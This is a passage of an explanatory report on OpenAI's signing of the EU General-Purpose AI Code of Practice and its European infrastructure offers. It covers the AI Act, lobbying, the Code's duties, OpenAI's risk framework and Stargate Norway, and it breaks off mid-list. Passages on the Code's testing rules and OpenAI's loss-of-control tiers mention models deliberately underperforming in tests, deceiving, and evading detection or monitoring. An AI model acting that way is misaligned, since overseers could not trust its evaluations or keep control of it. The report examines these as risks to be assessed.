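# OpenAI for Countries in Europe and OpenAI's Signing of the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

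## The July 2025 announcement and how it joined regulation to investment

On 11 July 2025 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, announced that it intended to sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for AI companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI law. In the same post it launched the European part of OpenAI for Countries, a programme of data centres, education projects, government partnerships and start-up funds. Work on the Code had begun separately in 2024, as part of putting the EU's law into effect. OpenAI had started its programme only two months before the post, as an extension of its US data-centre business.

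### The AI Act and the Code

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It regulates particular uses of AI, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. OpenAI's *A Primer on the EU AI Act* (2024) lists four of these duties. Providers must write technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. They must also write documentation for businesses that build on the model, have a policy for respecting EU copyright law, and provide a summary of the content used for training. The Act treats the most capable models as posing "systemic risk", its term for the risk of large-scale harm, and sets the technical threshold at about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training. Providers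 of these models must also test for and reduce the risks, notify the Commission, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack.

The Act requires providers to have a copyright policy, but it left details such as what an adequate policy contains to a code of practice, due by May 2025. The Commission appointed 13 independent experts, who began drafting in September 2024 and took comments from about 1,000 participants, as Kroet reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (2025). They went through three drafts and missed the May deadline. The final text came out on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began to apply on 2 August.

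The Code has three chapters. Transparency and Copyright apply to every provider of a general-purpose model, while Safety and Security applies only to the few with the most advanced models. Companies that sign and follow the Code can use it to prove that they comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), this gives them less paperwork and more legal certainty. The law firm Paul, Weiss pointed out that the Code adds no legal duties, so a company that declines to sign must still obey the Act and find another way to prove that it does. Before any of this could take effect, the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, had to judge the Code adequate.

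By then, political priorities in Brussels had shifted. The Commission's AI Continent Action Plan, published in April 2025, aimed to make Europe a leader in AI, partly by cutting red tape. The European Parliament's research service thought this left the Code in a difficult position, because the Code was meant to spell out rules from a law written before the shift (EPRS, 2025).

### OpenAI for Countries

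OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries on 7 May 2025 as part of Stargate, the American data-centre project it had announced in January with President Trump, Oracle and SoftBank. Governments had been asking for similar projects, according to the launch post (OpenAI, 2025). The company offered to help them build domestic data centres, adapt ChatGPT to their languages and public services, and raise national start-up funds with local money and some of its own. It hoped for ten projects in the first phase.

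In return, partner countries would invest in the wider Stargate project, "and thus in continued US-led AI leadership". OpenAI would coordinate with the US government, whose power over exports let it influence where the technology could go, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told Axios that the world would have to choose between "democratic" and "autocratic" AI, by which he mainly meant American and Chinese systems.

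The Decoder's *OpenAI launches a program to partner with governments on global AI infrastructure* concluded that Europe's role was largely undefined, apart from being a market and a provider of infrastructure for US-led AI. That is a fair description of the part of the programme about investing in Stargate. It is less fair to the rest, because a data centre inside a country gives that country some control over its own data, and OpenAI made a point of offering this.

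### The post of 11 July

A day after the Code came out, an OpenAI spokesman said the company still had to examine it before deciding, as Stieffatre reported in *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector's major players*. By that evening, OpenAI had announced its "intention to sign" in *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, on condition that the AI Board formally approved the current version. An update that OpenAI added the same day to its older primer on the AI Act refers to "our decision to sign", with no condition. The condition was easy to meet, but it meant that OpenAI could have reconsidered if the member states had insisted on a stricter text.

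The post then listed five offers under the heading "European Rollout". OpenAI offered to join bids for the EU's AI gigafactories, which are planned EU-backed computing sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each. It also offered to bring ChatGPT Edu, the version for education, to schools in more countries after Estonia, develop new partnerships with governments, help raise national start-up funds, and hold a policy hackathon on AI uptake in Brussels in September.

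Several of these predated the July post. The start-up funds, the customised ChatGPT and the general idea of local data centres came from the May launch, and OpenAI had been citing the Estonian schools project since at least April, when it announced its first EU Economic Blueprint, a set of policy proposals. The gigafactory bids and the hackathon were new. OpenAI also dropped the American framing. The July post does not mention Stargate, coordination with Washington or US leadership, and OpenAI wrote instead of AI "of Europe, by Europe, and for Europe".

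OpenAI also asked for compliance with the Code and the Act to be as simple as possible for European start-ups and smaller firms. It wanted the EU to assess how its rules affect the pace of adoption and the supply of AI's "raw materials, including energy and training data", and to provide enough long-term certainty for investors to fund infrastructure. The April Blueprint had made much the same case for simpler rules and for more chips, data and energy. Simpler compliance would help OpenAI's smaller competitors and customers more than OpenAI itself. The mention of training data concerns OpenAI more directly, because access to that data depends largely on copyright and privacy law, and copyright is the subject of one of the Code's three chapters.

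OpenAI's post linked the Code, a compliance document, to data centres mostly by assertion. OpenAI wrote that the Code "opens the door" to the AI Continent Action Plan, and that it was launching an infrastructure campaign with the Code as a "springboard". It complained that in Europe "the limelight has been taken by regulation" and said it was time to "flip the script". It argued that the Code would work best if the EU aligned it with the Action Plan to form the backbone of a single AI strategy, and urged the AI Board, which was about to rule on the Code, to embrace that vision.

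Nothing in the Code's three chapters is about building data centres, supplying energy or funding start-ups. The post's remark about certainty comes closest to explaining how the Code would encourage investment. Investors like settled rules, and the Code settles some. That is reasonable, but it would apply equally to any company's signature and to any investment.

In the post, OpenAI did not make any of the five offers depend on lighter regulation or threaten to withdraw anything if the EU ignored its requests. The only explicit condition tied its signature to the AI Board's approval. The offers are also loosely worded, which matters for judging them later. OpenAI had "submitted Expressions of Interest" in the gigafactories, was "interested in helping to raise" the start-up funds and wanted "to work with" governments. It named no sums, and the only timing it gave was for the September hackathon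 and for meetings and news over the summer and autumn.

### Who else signed

OpenAI was the second leading AI company to commit to the code, after France's Mistral AI, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* reports that Mistral was nonetheless among the European companies that had recently asked for a two-year delay of the AI Act, which the Commission refused.

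Meta said on 18 July that it would not sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach*, 2025). Around the same time, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that his company would probably sign, in remarks that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduced. Anthropic committed to signing later in the month.

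Google did not agree to sign until 30 July. Its statement, *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, raised concerns about departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals, and requirements that might expose trade secrets. Elon Musk's xAI agreed to sign only the Safety and Security chapter and called other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation", The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported. xAI therefore has to prove by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

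The Commission published the first list on 1 August, the day it confirmed the Code as adequate. It had 26 signatories, among them Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Germany's Aleph Alpha, as Kroet wrote in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. The list then grew and later shrank. An earlier version of the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) has 28 names, with xAI listed separately for its one chapter. The current version from the European Commission has 21, again with xAI apart:

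- **Large American companies and AI developers:** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, ServiceNow, WRITER
- **All others:** AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Mistral AI, Open Hippo, Pleias

AI Studio Delta is new to the list of signatories, and eight small organisations no longer appear on it: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. None of the large developers has left. The Commission gives no reason for the removals. The lack of a general-purpose model would not by itself explain them, because any "potential future provider" can also sign the Code, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

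OpenAI has since publicized its early commitment to the code, and its claim has broadened slightly. In August 2025, Lehane wrote to California's governor that OpenAI had been the first US AI company "to announce our intent to sign", in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). That is consistent with MLex's account, although Lehane dated the announcement to "last week" when it was a month old. In January 2026, OpenAI described itself as the first US AI lab "to sign" in *The next chapter for AI in the EU* (2026). In June, it described itself as the first US company of any kind to sign in *Supporting Europe's work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026).

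OpenAI's announcement was separate from its signing of the code. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) records that the AI Office published its invitation on 17 July, six days after OpenAI's post, and said it would list the signatories publicly on 1 August. The lists are alphabetical and do not give signing dates. OpenAI may well have returned its form before Microsoft, Anthropic or Amazon did, but the public record supports only the August 2025 wording.

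### Accepting the rules, or using them

The simplest explanation of the announcement is that OpenAI accepted rules in a market it wanted to serve. The Act's duties would bind it from 2 August whether or not it signed, and OpenAI described EU member states as among its top markets for subscribers, developers and business customers. Signing offered an easier way to prove compliance, and Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) reported that signatories were expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. OpenAI could also build on existing practices, including its Preparedness Framework, which it first published in 2023 as a policy for assessing severe risks from its models. Almost every large rival made the same decision within three weeks, which suggests that ordinary commercial reasons were sufficient.

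Signing also had some political downside. The US government's mission to the EU had sent the Commission a letter objecting to the Code in April, and Bertuzzi reported that Washington accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. OpenAI's largest project had been announced beside President Trump, and going first among American companies could displease the White House.

OpenAI's earlier voluntary commitments in Europe are weaker evidence of goodwill than they look. On 25 September 2024 the company signed the three core commitments of the AI Pact, a scheme for companies to prepare for the Act before it applied. It agreed to adopt an AI governance strategy, map "to the extent feasible" which of its systems might count as high-risk, and promote AI literacy among staff, none of which required changing its models.

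The less charitable account is that OpenAI used compliance to gain access and influence. The best documents for this account date from 2022, when the AI Act was still a draft. For *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023), Perrigo obtained Commission records through freedom-of-information requests. Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022 and expressed concern that general-purpose systems would be classed as high-risk, which carries strict duties under the Act. In September OpenAI followed up with a seven-page white paper, in which it argued that GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT, was not itself high-risk. It also opposed an amendment that would have classed systems as high-risk if they produced text or images that people could mistake for human work. The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and gave the makers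 of models like GPT-3 a shorter list of duties.

Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, told Perrigo that OpenAI "got what they asked for". That was true, but Google and Microsoft had lobbied in the same direction, and the records cannot show whose argument persuaded anyone. OpenAI replied that policymakers had requested its views and that it supported the EU's aims. A month before the article appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told reporters that the company might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply, though he soon took that back.

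The evidence for the Code itself is more circumstantial. OpenAI says it took part in the drafting. *Coded for Privileged Access*, by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, reports that model providers, including OpenAI, had dedicated workshops with the chairs of the drafting groups, which some 350 other organisations could not attend. In the larger meetings, participants submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted on them, and they could not unmute themselves. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, denied any "structural favouring" and said everyone had used the same channels, but the provider-only workshops seem inconsistent with that.

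The groups also traced how the text changed between the second and third drafts. Large-scale illegal discrimination moved from the risks that providers must assess to a list of optional ones, and a duty to check the copyright status of outside datasets became a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain information. Google and Microsoft had used identical wording to ask for the first change. But the lobby papers that the groups quote come from Google, Microsoft and Meta, not OpenAI. Nemitz and Oueslati, in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025), made a related complaint that a few leading US companies had private meetings and early sight of the text near the end, and that companies could use the threat of not signing to dilute it. They do not name OpenAI either. OpenAI had the access, but there is no record of what it asked for.

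OpenAI paired its signature with talk of growth, but this proves little about its motive, since other companies did the same. Anthropic also presented the Code as working alongside the AI Continent Action Plan, and Google included a forecast that AI could add €1.4 trillion a year to Europe's economy. OpenAI went further only by linking its signature to a programme of its own.

A month later, OpenAI gave the clearest sign that it saw the signature as useful beyond compliance. In his letter of 11 August, Lehane asked California Governor Gavin Newsom to treat developers of the most advanced models as compliant with state requirements if they had signed a parallel framework such as the Code, or had a safety agreement with a relevant US federal agency. OpenAI met both conditions. Had California agreed, signing the voluntary Code would have been enough to satisfy any safety rules the state later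 wrote.

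## What the signature requires and how OpenAI has carried it out

### The Code's legal effect

Following the Code helps OpenAI show that it complies with the AI Act, but the Code's objectives include a warning that this is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The warning appears in the *Code of Practice Explorer*, an online edition of the text from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk.

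In practice, signing the Code mainly changes how the AI Office supervises a company. The Office focuses on whether signatories follow the Code. Other companies must report their own measures and explain how these satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's. The European Commission warns that these companies may also face more requests for information and access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about how they work.

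The Commission also said that if a signatory had not put every measure in place immediately after signing, the AI Office would presume good faith and offer help. Signatories can withdraw at any time. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, and signatories can decide whether to sign an updated version.

They have also set up a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. The European Commission says the taskforce is meant to help companies apply the Code consistently. It presumably gives OpenAI a regular place to discuss with its regulator what the Code's vaguer terms require.

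The AI Office had no power to enforce any of this for the first year, until 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

### The Transparency and Copyright chapters

Under the Transparency chapter, a signatory documents each model it puts on the EU market and keeps each version of the documentation for ten years. It may use a standard Model Documentation Form. Businesses that build on the model should receive the items meant for them without asking, according to the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*. If they need more, the signatory normally has 14 days to supply it. The AI Office gets its items only on request, and only those it strictly needs. The Code encourages companies to consider publishing the information but does not require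 it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*.

The Copyright chapter requires a written policy in a single document, and publishing a summary is again optional. EU law lets companies copy works for data mining if they have lawful access to them and the owners have not reserved their rights. Signatories therefore promise that their crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, will respect paywalls and obey robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a website crawlers should avoid. The crawlers must also skip sites that European courts or authorities recognise as infringing copyright persistently and on a commercial scale.

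Signatories must also take proportionate technical steps to stop the model from unlawfully reproducing protected training material, forbid infringing uses in their terms, and give rightsholders a way to complain. According to the text hosted by the Future of Life Institute, following the chapter does not by itself amount to complying with copyright law, which remains a matter for the courts.

### The Safety and Security chapter

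The drafters' statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the longest chapter of the code, assumes that only 5 to 15 providers will fall under the chapter's duties and gives OpenAI's o3 model as an example.

A signatory first writes a framework explaining how it will assess and limit systemic risks, and must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. The framework must cover at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents; large cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. For each risk, the signatory must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must also outline the safeguards each tier requires and estimate when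 its models will pass the highest tier reached so far.

Before releasing the model, the signatory tests it. The tests must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as a realistic attacker could and reduce the chance that it deliberately underperforms. The signatory then decides, allowing a safety margin, whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead.

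Qualified outside evaluators must test the model too, unless it is no riskier than one the company has already assessed, or the company searched early and could not appoint anyone suitable. After release, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than an earlier one.

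By the time it releases a model, the company must give the AI Office a model report that justifies the decision to release it. The report includes test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the conditions under which the company's reasoning would no longer hold. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it submits an interim report first.

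The security duties are meant to prevent theft of a model or unauthorised access to it. A company must plan for malicious insiders and for outside groups roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access. This minimum does not include state attackers, but a company must also plan for any other attackers it expects.

When a model's involvement leads to a serious incident, the signatory must send the AI Office a first report within:

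- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights

The deadline for the first report runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. The company must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

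### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026, more than ten months after announcing that it would sign the Code. The document addresses both the Code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. For the Code, OpenAI describes it as the "publicly available summary" of its Safety and Security Framework, so the publication date does not show when OpenAI finished the full version or sent it to the AI Office. The delay was not necessarily a breach, because the Code sets no date for a public summary and requires one only as far as it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

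The document covers the Code's four risks. OpenAI counts as systemic any foreseeable and material risk of severe harm from its most advanced models, including the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. The Code contains no such figures. The word "including" means smaller harms could also count, but OpenAI gives no lower threshold.

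For three of the four risks, OpenAI sorts models into three tiers:

| Risk | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Gives help similar to public resources, or material help with known methods | Lets small groups scale up attacks, for example by automating them from start to finish | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack |
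| CBRN | Adds little to public information, or gives experts minor help | Helps people with basic training create known biological or chemical threats | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help |
| Loss of control | Does complex tasks below expert level and deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests | Matches a human expert on long tasks and reliably evades detection in various tests | Outperforms top experts, and monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it is evading control |

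OpenAI treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools and prompting may bring out more capability. It also says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out.

OpenAI decides whether to release a model based on its residual risk, the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. If that risk exceeds an acceptable level, OpenAI will not deploy the model unless it adds enough safeguards to bring the risk down to that level. The public document does not explain what level is acceptable. It also omits which safeguards each tier requires and when OpenAI expects to reach the next tier. The Code requires the framework to include both, and the full version may do so.

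OpenAI Ireland Limited is the legal provider of OpenAI's most advanced models in the EU and is responsible for complying with the Code, while the American company OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with the Californian law. The Irish company's board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes and reviews important changes to the framework, as does a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The document does not explain whether the Irish directors could stop a release. It refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how OpenAI decides on deployment.

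### How the process would work for a new model

Suppose OpenAI trains a model that is much better than its predecessors at finding software flaws. Before release, the company runs automated tests, having decided in advance which scores would indicate a new risk tier. The model reaches the Tier 2 score for cyber offence but does poorly in a more realistic exercise. OpenAI asks specialists to try to misuse the model, and outside evaluators run their own tests. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. If the results still do not rule out Tier 2, OpenAI could treat the model as having reached it, as it has done in similar cases.

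OpenAI then considers safeguards, which might include blocking certain requests, watching for suspicious accounts and reserving the strongest cyber features for approved users. Its internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation. OpenAI delays the release if too much risk remains. Otherwise, it records why it considers the risk acceptable and what could undermine that reasoning, such as a reliable way around the blocks on requests. It includes this record in the model report it sends to the AI Office, and publishes a system card describing the model's tests and safeguards.

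Three months later, OpenAI wants to give the model a tool that lets it work unattended for days. If this materially changes what the model can do, the Code requires a new assessment and an updated report before the tool becomes available. If nothing triggers an earlier update, OpenAI decides after six months whether the report needs one. It skips this check if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed.

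### Where the framework falls short of the Code

Harmful manipulation is the clearest gap. OpenAI has a heading for it but no tiers, and calls its approach "exploratory" because the field is new. It argues that many of these risks, such as influence operations, are better handled by monitoring after release than by testing before it. This is partly right because the harm from an influence campaign depends on who runs it and how far it spreads, which laboratory tests cannot measure. But the Code also covers a model's ability to persuade or deceive people over a long conversation, which a company can test before release.

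The Code does not allow the exception either. A company may replace tiers with other criteria only for risks outside the four that the Code names, and manipulation is one of the four. According to a November 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025), Google DeepMind already had a framework that organised its risks, including harmful manipulation, around capability thresholds, so tiers of some kind seem feasible for manipulation.

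OpenAI has a full set of risk tiers for loss of control, but says that those unrelated to AI self-improvement "remain exploratory and may evolve substantially". Its treatment of nuclear and radiological risks is similarly undeveloped. OpenAI says that it cannot fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and that physical barriers such as access to fissile material make these weapons hard to build. That is a reasonable explanation for limited testing, though the Code mentions substitute tests for classified material.

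The framework's language on outside experts is weaker than the Code's. OpenAI "may solicit and obtain" their input, whereas the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code makes outside evaluation the default. OpenAI may well do more than this wording requires, since the framework elsewhere lists third-party evaluations among the evidence OpenAI considers when deciding whether a model has reached a threshold.

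The framework applies to models that OpenAI has released. It applies to internal models only "in some cases", for risks that come from getting around oversight, and OpenAI gives no reason for this limit. The Code requires a full assessment only before a model goes on the market, but it requires lighter checks throughout development. A company may continue developing or using a model only if the risks are acceptable. A powerful model that OpenAI uses only in-house could therefore raise risks that the Code covers but the public framework does not.

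OpenAI's six-monthly review is also looser than the Code's. The Code requires an updated report on a company's most capable models at least every six months, unless an exception applies. OpenAI promises only to decide every six months whether to update. Its first exception applies if capabilities have not "materially" changed, while the Code's applies only if there has been no change at all, including in a model's tendencies and the tools it can use. New releases may make the difference less important. GPT-5.5 reached the EU market on 23 April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), and GPT-6 Astra followed less than six months later, on 3 September.

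### Documentation, copyright and training data

OpenAI has set up the contact points that the Transparency and Copyright chapters require. Its customer help page, *EU AI Act*, offers one form for requesting model documentation and for complaining about compliance with the Copyright chapter. Outsiders cannot check how complete the documentation is or how OpenAI handles the complaints. The page does not mention a published copyright policy, though OpenAI does not have to publish one. OpenAI's own account of its compliance, *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), covers safety, security and the labelling of AI-generated content but does not mention copyright.

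The AI Act, not the Code, requires OpenAI to publish summaries of its training data, and OpenAI was slow to do so. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that OpenAI gave only a very brief description of its data when it released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duty took effect. In March 2026, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, in Tech Policy Press, reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had still not published a proper summary.

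OpenAI's first summary for GPT-5.5 is dated 29 July 2026, three months after the model's release. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (OpenAI, 2026) is dated the following day. The start of enforcement on 2 August probably explains this timing better than the signature a year earlier. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI finished the summary the day before release.

The summaries lack some of the most useful details. The Commission's template asks for the top 10 percent of crawled domain names, although it was unclear whether this meant 10 percent overall or for each type of content (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*). OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists only the kinds of sources used, such as research repositories, government resources and document-sharing services, so a publisher cannot tell from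 it whether OpenAI used the publisher's website.

Other companies do the same. In August 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found that no provider had named the websites it crawled. Most also did not say which version of Common Crawl, a regularly updated archive of web pages, they had used. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra gives no version either.

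On copyright, OpenAI says its crawler is designed to respect robots.txt and is not designed to get around paywalls. Its approach to pirate sites matches the Code less closely, because it uses a US government list of "notorious markets" as one signal for excluding sites and does not mention the European rulings that the Code refers to. OpenAI also says its crawled data goes back to about March 2013, more than two years before the company existed, but does not explain where the earliest material came from.

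The AI Accountability Lab, which is based at Trinity College Dublin, also grades the summaries. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* gives all six of the OpenAI summaries graded so far a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Google and Anthropic received similar grades, while Pleias, a small French signatory, received A+ on both measures for some of its models. The lab could not find summaries for four OpenAI models that it thinks need them: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-OSS and Sora 2. Sol might not need its own summary if it is based on GPT-5.6 Luna, which has one.

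### What changed because of the signature

Much of what OpenAI presents as compliance predates the Code. In its July 2026 account, OpenAI says that "for years" it has tested models before release, published system cards, brought in outside testers and maintained its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. When it launched the new framework, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. The new framework applies relevant parts of the older one to specific legal duties, and the older one still covers practices that go beyond the law.

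According to the Future of Life Institute, in November 2025 the Preparedness Framework tracked biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and left areas such as long-range autonomy and nuclear risks for further research. The new framework adds harmful manipulation and a broader category for loss of control, in line with the Code. OpenAI calls these additions exploratory, and its firmer scales mostly cover risks it was already tracking.

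OpenAI also now promises model reports under the Code, a yearly assessment of the framework, oversight by the Irish board and a public record of important changes within 30 days. It would probably have done some of this without signing, because the Act requires risk assessment and incident reporting, and OpenAI also uses the framework to comply with California's law. Even Meta, which did not sign the Code, has published training-data summaries.

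By signing, OpenAI committed to the Code's specific methods and deadlines, such as handing over an unredacted framework within five business days and using outside evaluators by default. The full framework and model reports are not public, so for now only OpenAI and the AI Office can tell how closely the company has followed these commitments.

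## What became of the infrastructure and partnership offers

OpenAI's best-known European project was a data centre in Norway, which the company announced under OpenAI for Countries in July 2025. It was not among the five offers OpenAI had made on 11 July.

### Stargate Norway

OpenAI called Stargate Norway its first European data-centre initiative under OpenAI for Countries. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway*, Nscale, a company that builds AI data centres and rents out their computing power, would design and build the site near Narvik, in Arctic Norway. A joint venture split equally between Nscale and Aker, a Norwegian industrial group, was expected to own it. The partners planned 230 megawatts of capacity, hoped to add another 290, and aimed to install 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. The site would run on renewable power. Aker and Nscale would work to give Norwegian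 start-ups and researchers priority access, and would offer spare capacity to users in Britain and northern Europe.

OpenAI's own role was modest. The company wrote that it "welcomes the opportunity to be an initial offtaker", meaning a customer that commits to buy computing capacity. It would own nothing at the site, and this statement was not a contract. Even so, OpenAI lent the project the Stargate name, and its *EU Economic Blueprint 2.0* (January 2026) still cited Narvik as a concrete example of OpenAI for Countries.

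OpenAI held talks about capacity at Narvik but did not reach an agreement with Nscale, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). On 15 April 2026, Nscale said that Microsoft would rent 30,000 more of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips there. Microsoft had already committed $6.2 billion to the site.

OpenAI did not describe this as a withdrawal. ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* quotes a spokesperson as saying the company was "moving ahead with our plans in Norway" and reports that it would work with Microsoft to get computing power there, as it does elsewhere. But the Stargate Norway name seemed to have disappeared, and the original announcement had not mentioned Microsoft. The ownership had also changed, as Aker and Nscale had agreed in March to fold their joint venture into Nscale, with Aker becoming Nscale's largest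 shareholder.

OpenAI may therefore run its models at Narvik as a customer of Microsoft, but neither company has said how much capacity OpenAI will get. OpenAI had not signed a contract with Nscale, so it did not break one. Still, it put its brand on the project and left Microsoft to make the long-term commitment that helps pay for it. Aker and Nscale made the promises to Norwegian start-ups and researchers, so OpenAI's smaller role does not by itself cancel them.

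Construction is going ahead more slowly than planned. In September 2026 the builder Hent had contracts for three buildings totalling 100 megawatts, which it plans to finish in 2027 (Fenstad, 2026, *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik*). Microsoft's additional chips will also start arriving only in 2027. The target of 100,000 chips by the end of 2026 looks unattainable.

The Narvik data centre would be outside the EU, because Norway is not a member. The partners promoted the site as Europe's first "AI gigafactory", but it has no connection with the EU scheme of that name, whose sites must be in EU countries. OpenAI paused its Stargate UK project with Nscale in April 2026, citing energy prices and the regulatory environment.

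### The AI gigafactories

OpenAI's offer to join gigafactory bids was even less binding. The EU had asked for expressions of interest by 20 June 2025 and received 76, covering 60 sites in 16 member states. They served to build a non-binding list of possible candidates and were "not formal applications", according to the European Commission's *Overwhelming response as 76 respondents express interest in the European AI Gigafactories* (2025). The Commission refused to name the respondents but let them identify themselves. OpenAI did so, but did not say which consortia it wanted to join.

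The Commission planned to open the formal competition for AI gigafactory sites in late 2025, but it did not open until 30 July 2026. It covers up to seven sites and falls under the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers. By the time it opened, ten countries were seeking to host a site, according to The Next Web's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (2026).

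The winning consortia will have to finance construction themselves. In return, the EU and member states promise to buy computing time once a site is running. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EU can buy computing time worth at most 17 percent of the cost of a site's computing infrastructure, and that participating states must at least match the EU's purchases. For €4 billion of equipment, the EU would buy at most €680 million of computing time. If the states only matched that, public buyers would cover about a third of the equipment's cost, and the consortium would need other customers for the rest.

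The public share is also uncertain. The Commission speaks of about €10 billion in public money and €20 billion from private investors, but the EU has committed only about €1 billion so far. Most of its remaining contribution depends on a long-term budget that member states have not yet agreed on.

The tender's control rules limit what an American company can do. Each consortium's coordinator must be established and effectively controlled in the EU, and the computing equipment must be located there. The consortium cannot subcontract core technical operations or data processing to companies established outside the EU. Bidders must also plan for a European-controlled software stack, including its cloud and AI layers, by the fourth year.

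OpenAI therefore could not lead a bid, but it could still take part. Companies from the United States, Britain, Japan and India may participate in the tender, according to Economía Digital's *Bruselas abre las gigafactorías de IA a países de fuera* (2026). Global service providers may also act as anchor customers, the large early buyers that make a site commercially viable. Open Future quotes a provision that these customers' services "may not be subject to the overall conditions of sovereignty" that apply to the gigafactory, although user screening and infrastructure safeguards still apply. A bidder that relies on a few such customers must show how it will bring in more European ones over time.

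This would suit OpenAI well because it could rent a large block of capacity and run its own services there without owning the site, roughly the role it first had in mind at Narvik. A letter of intent from OpenAI would also help a bidder, because bidders can use such letters as the evidence of demand requested in the tender.

OpenAI is not among the named members of three of the bids:

- **France:** the AION consortium brings together Artefact, Bull, Capgemini, EDF, the iliad Group and its data-centre arm Scaleway, Orange and the investment firm Ardian, according to World Nuclear News' *EDF joins alliance to support AI Gigafactory bid*.
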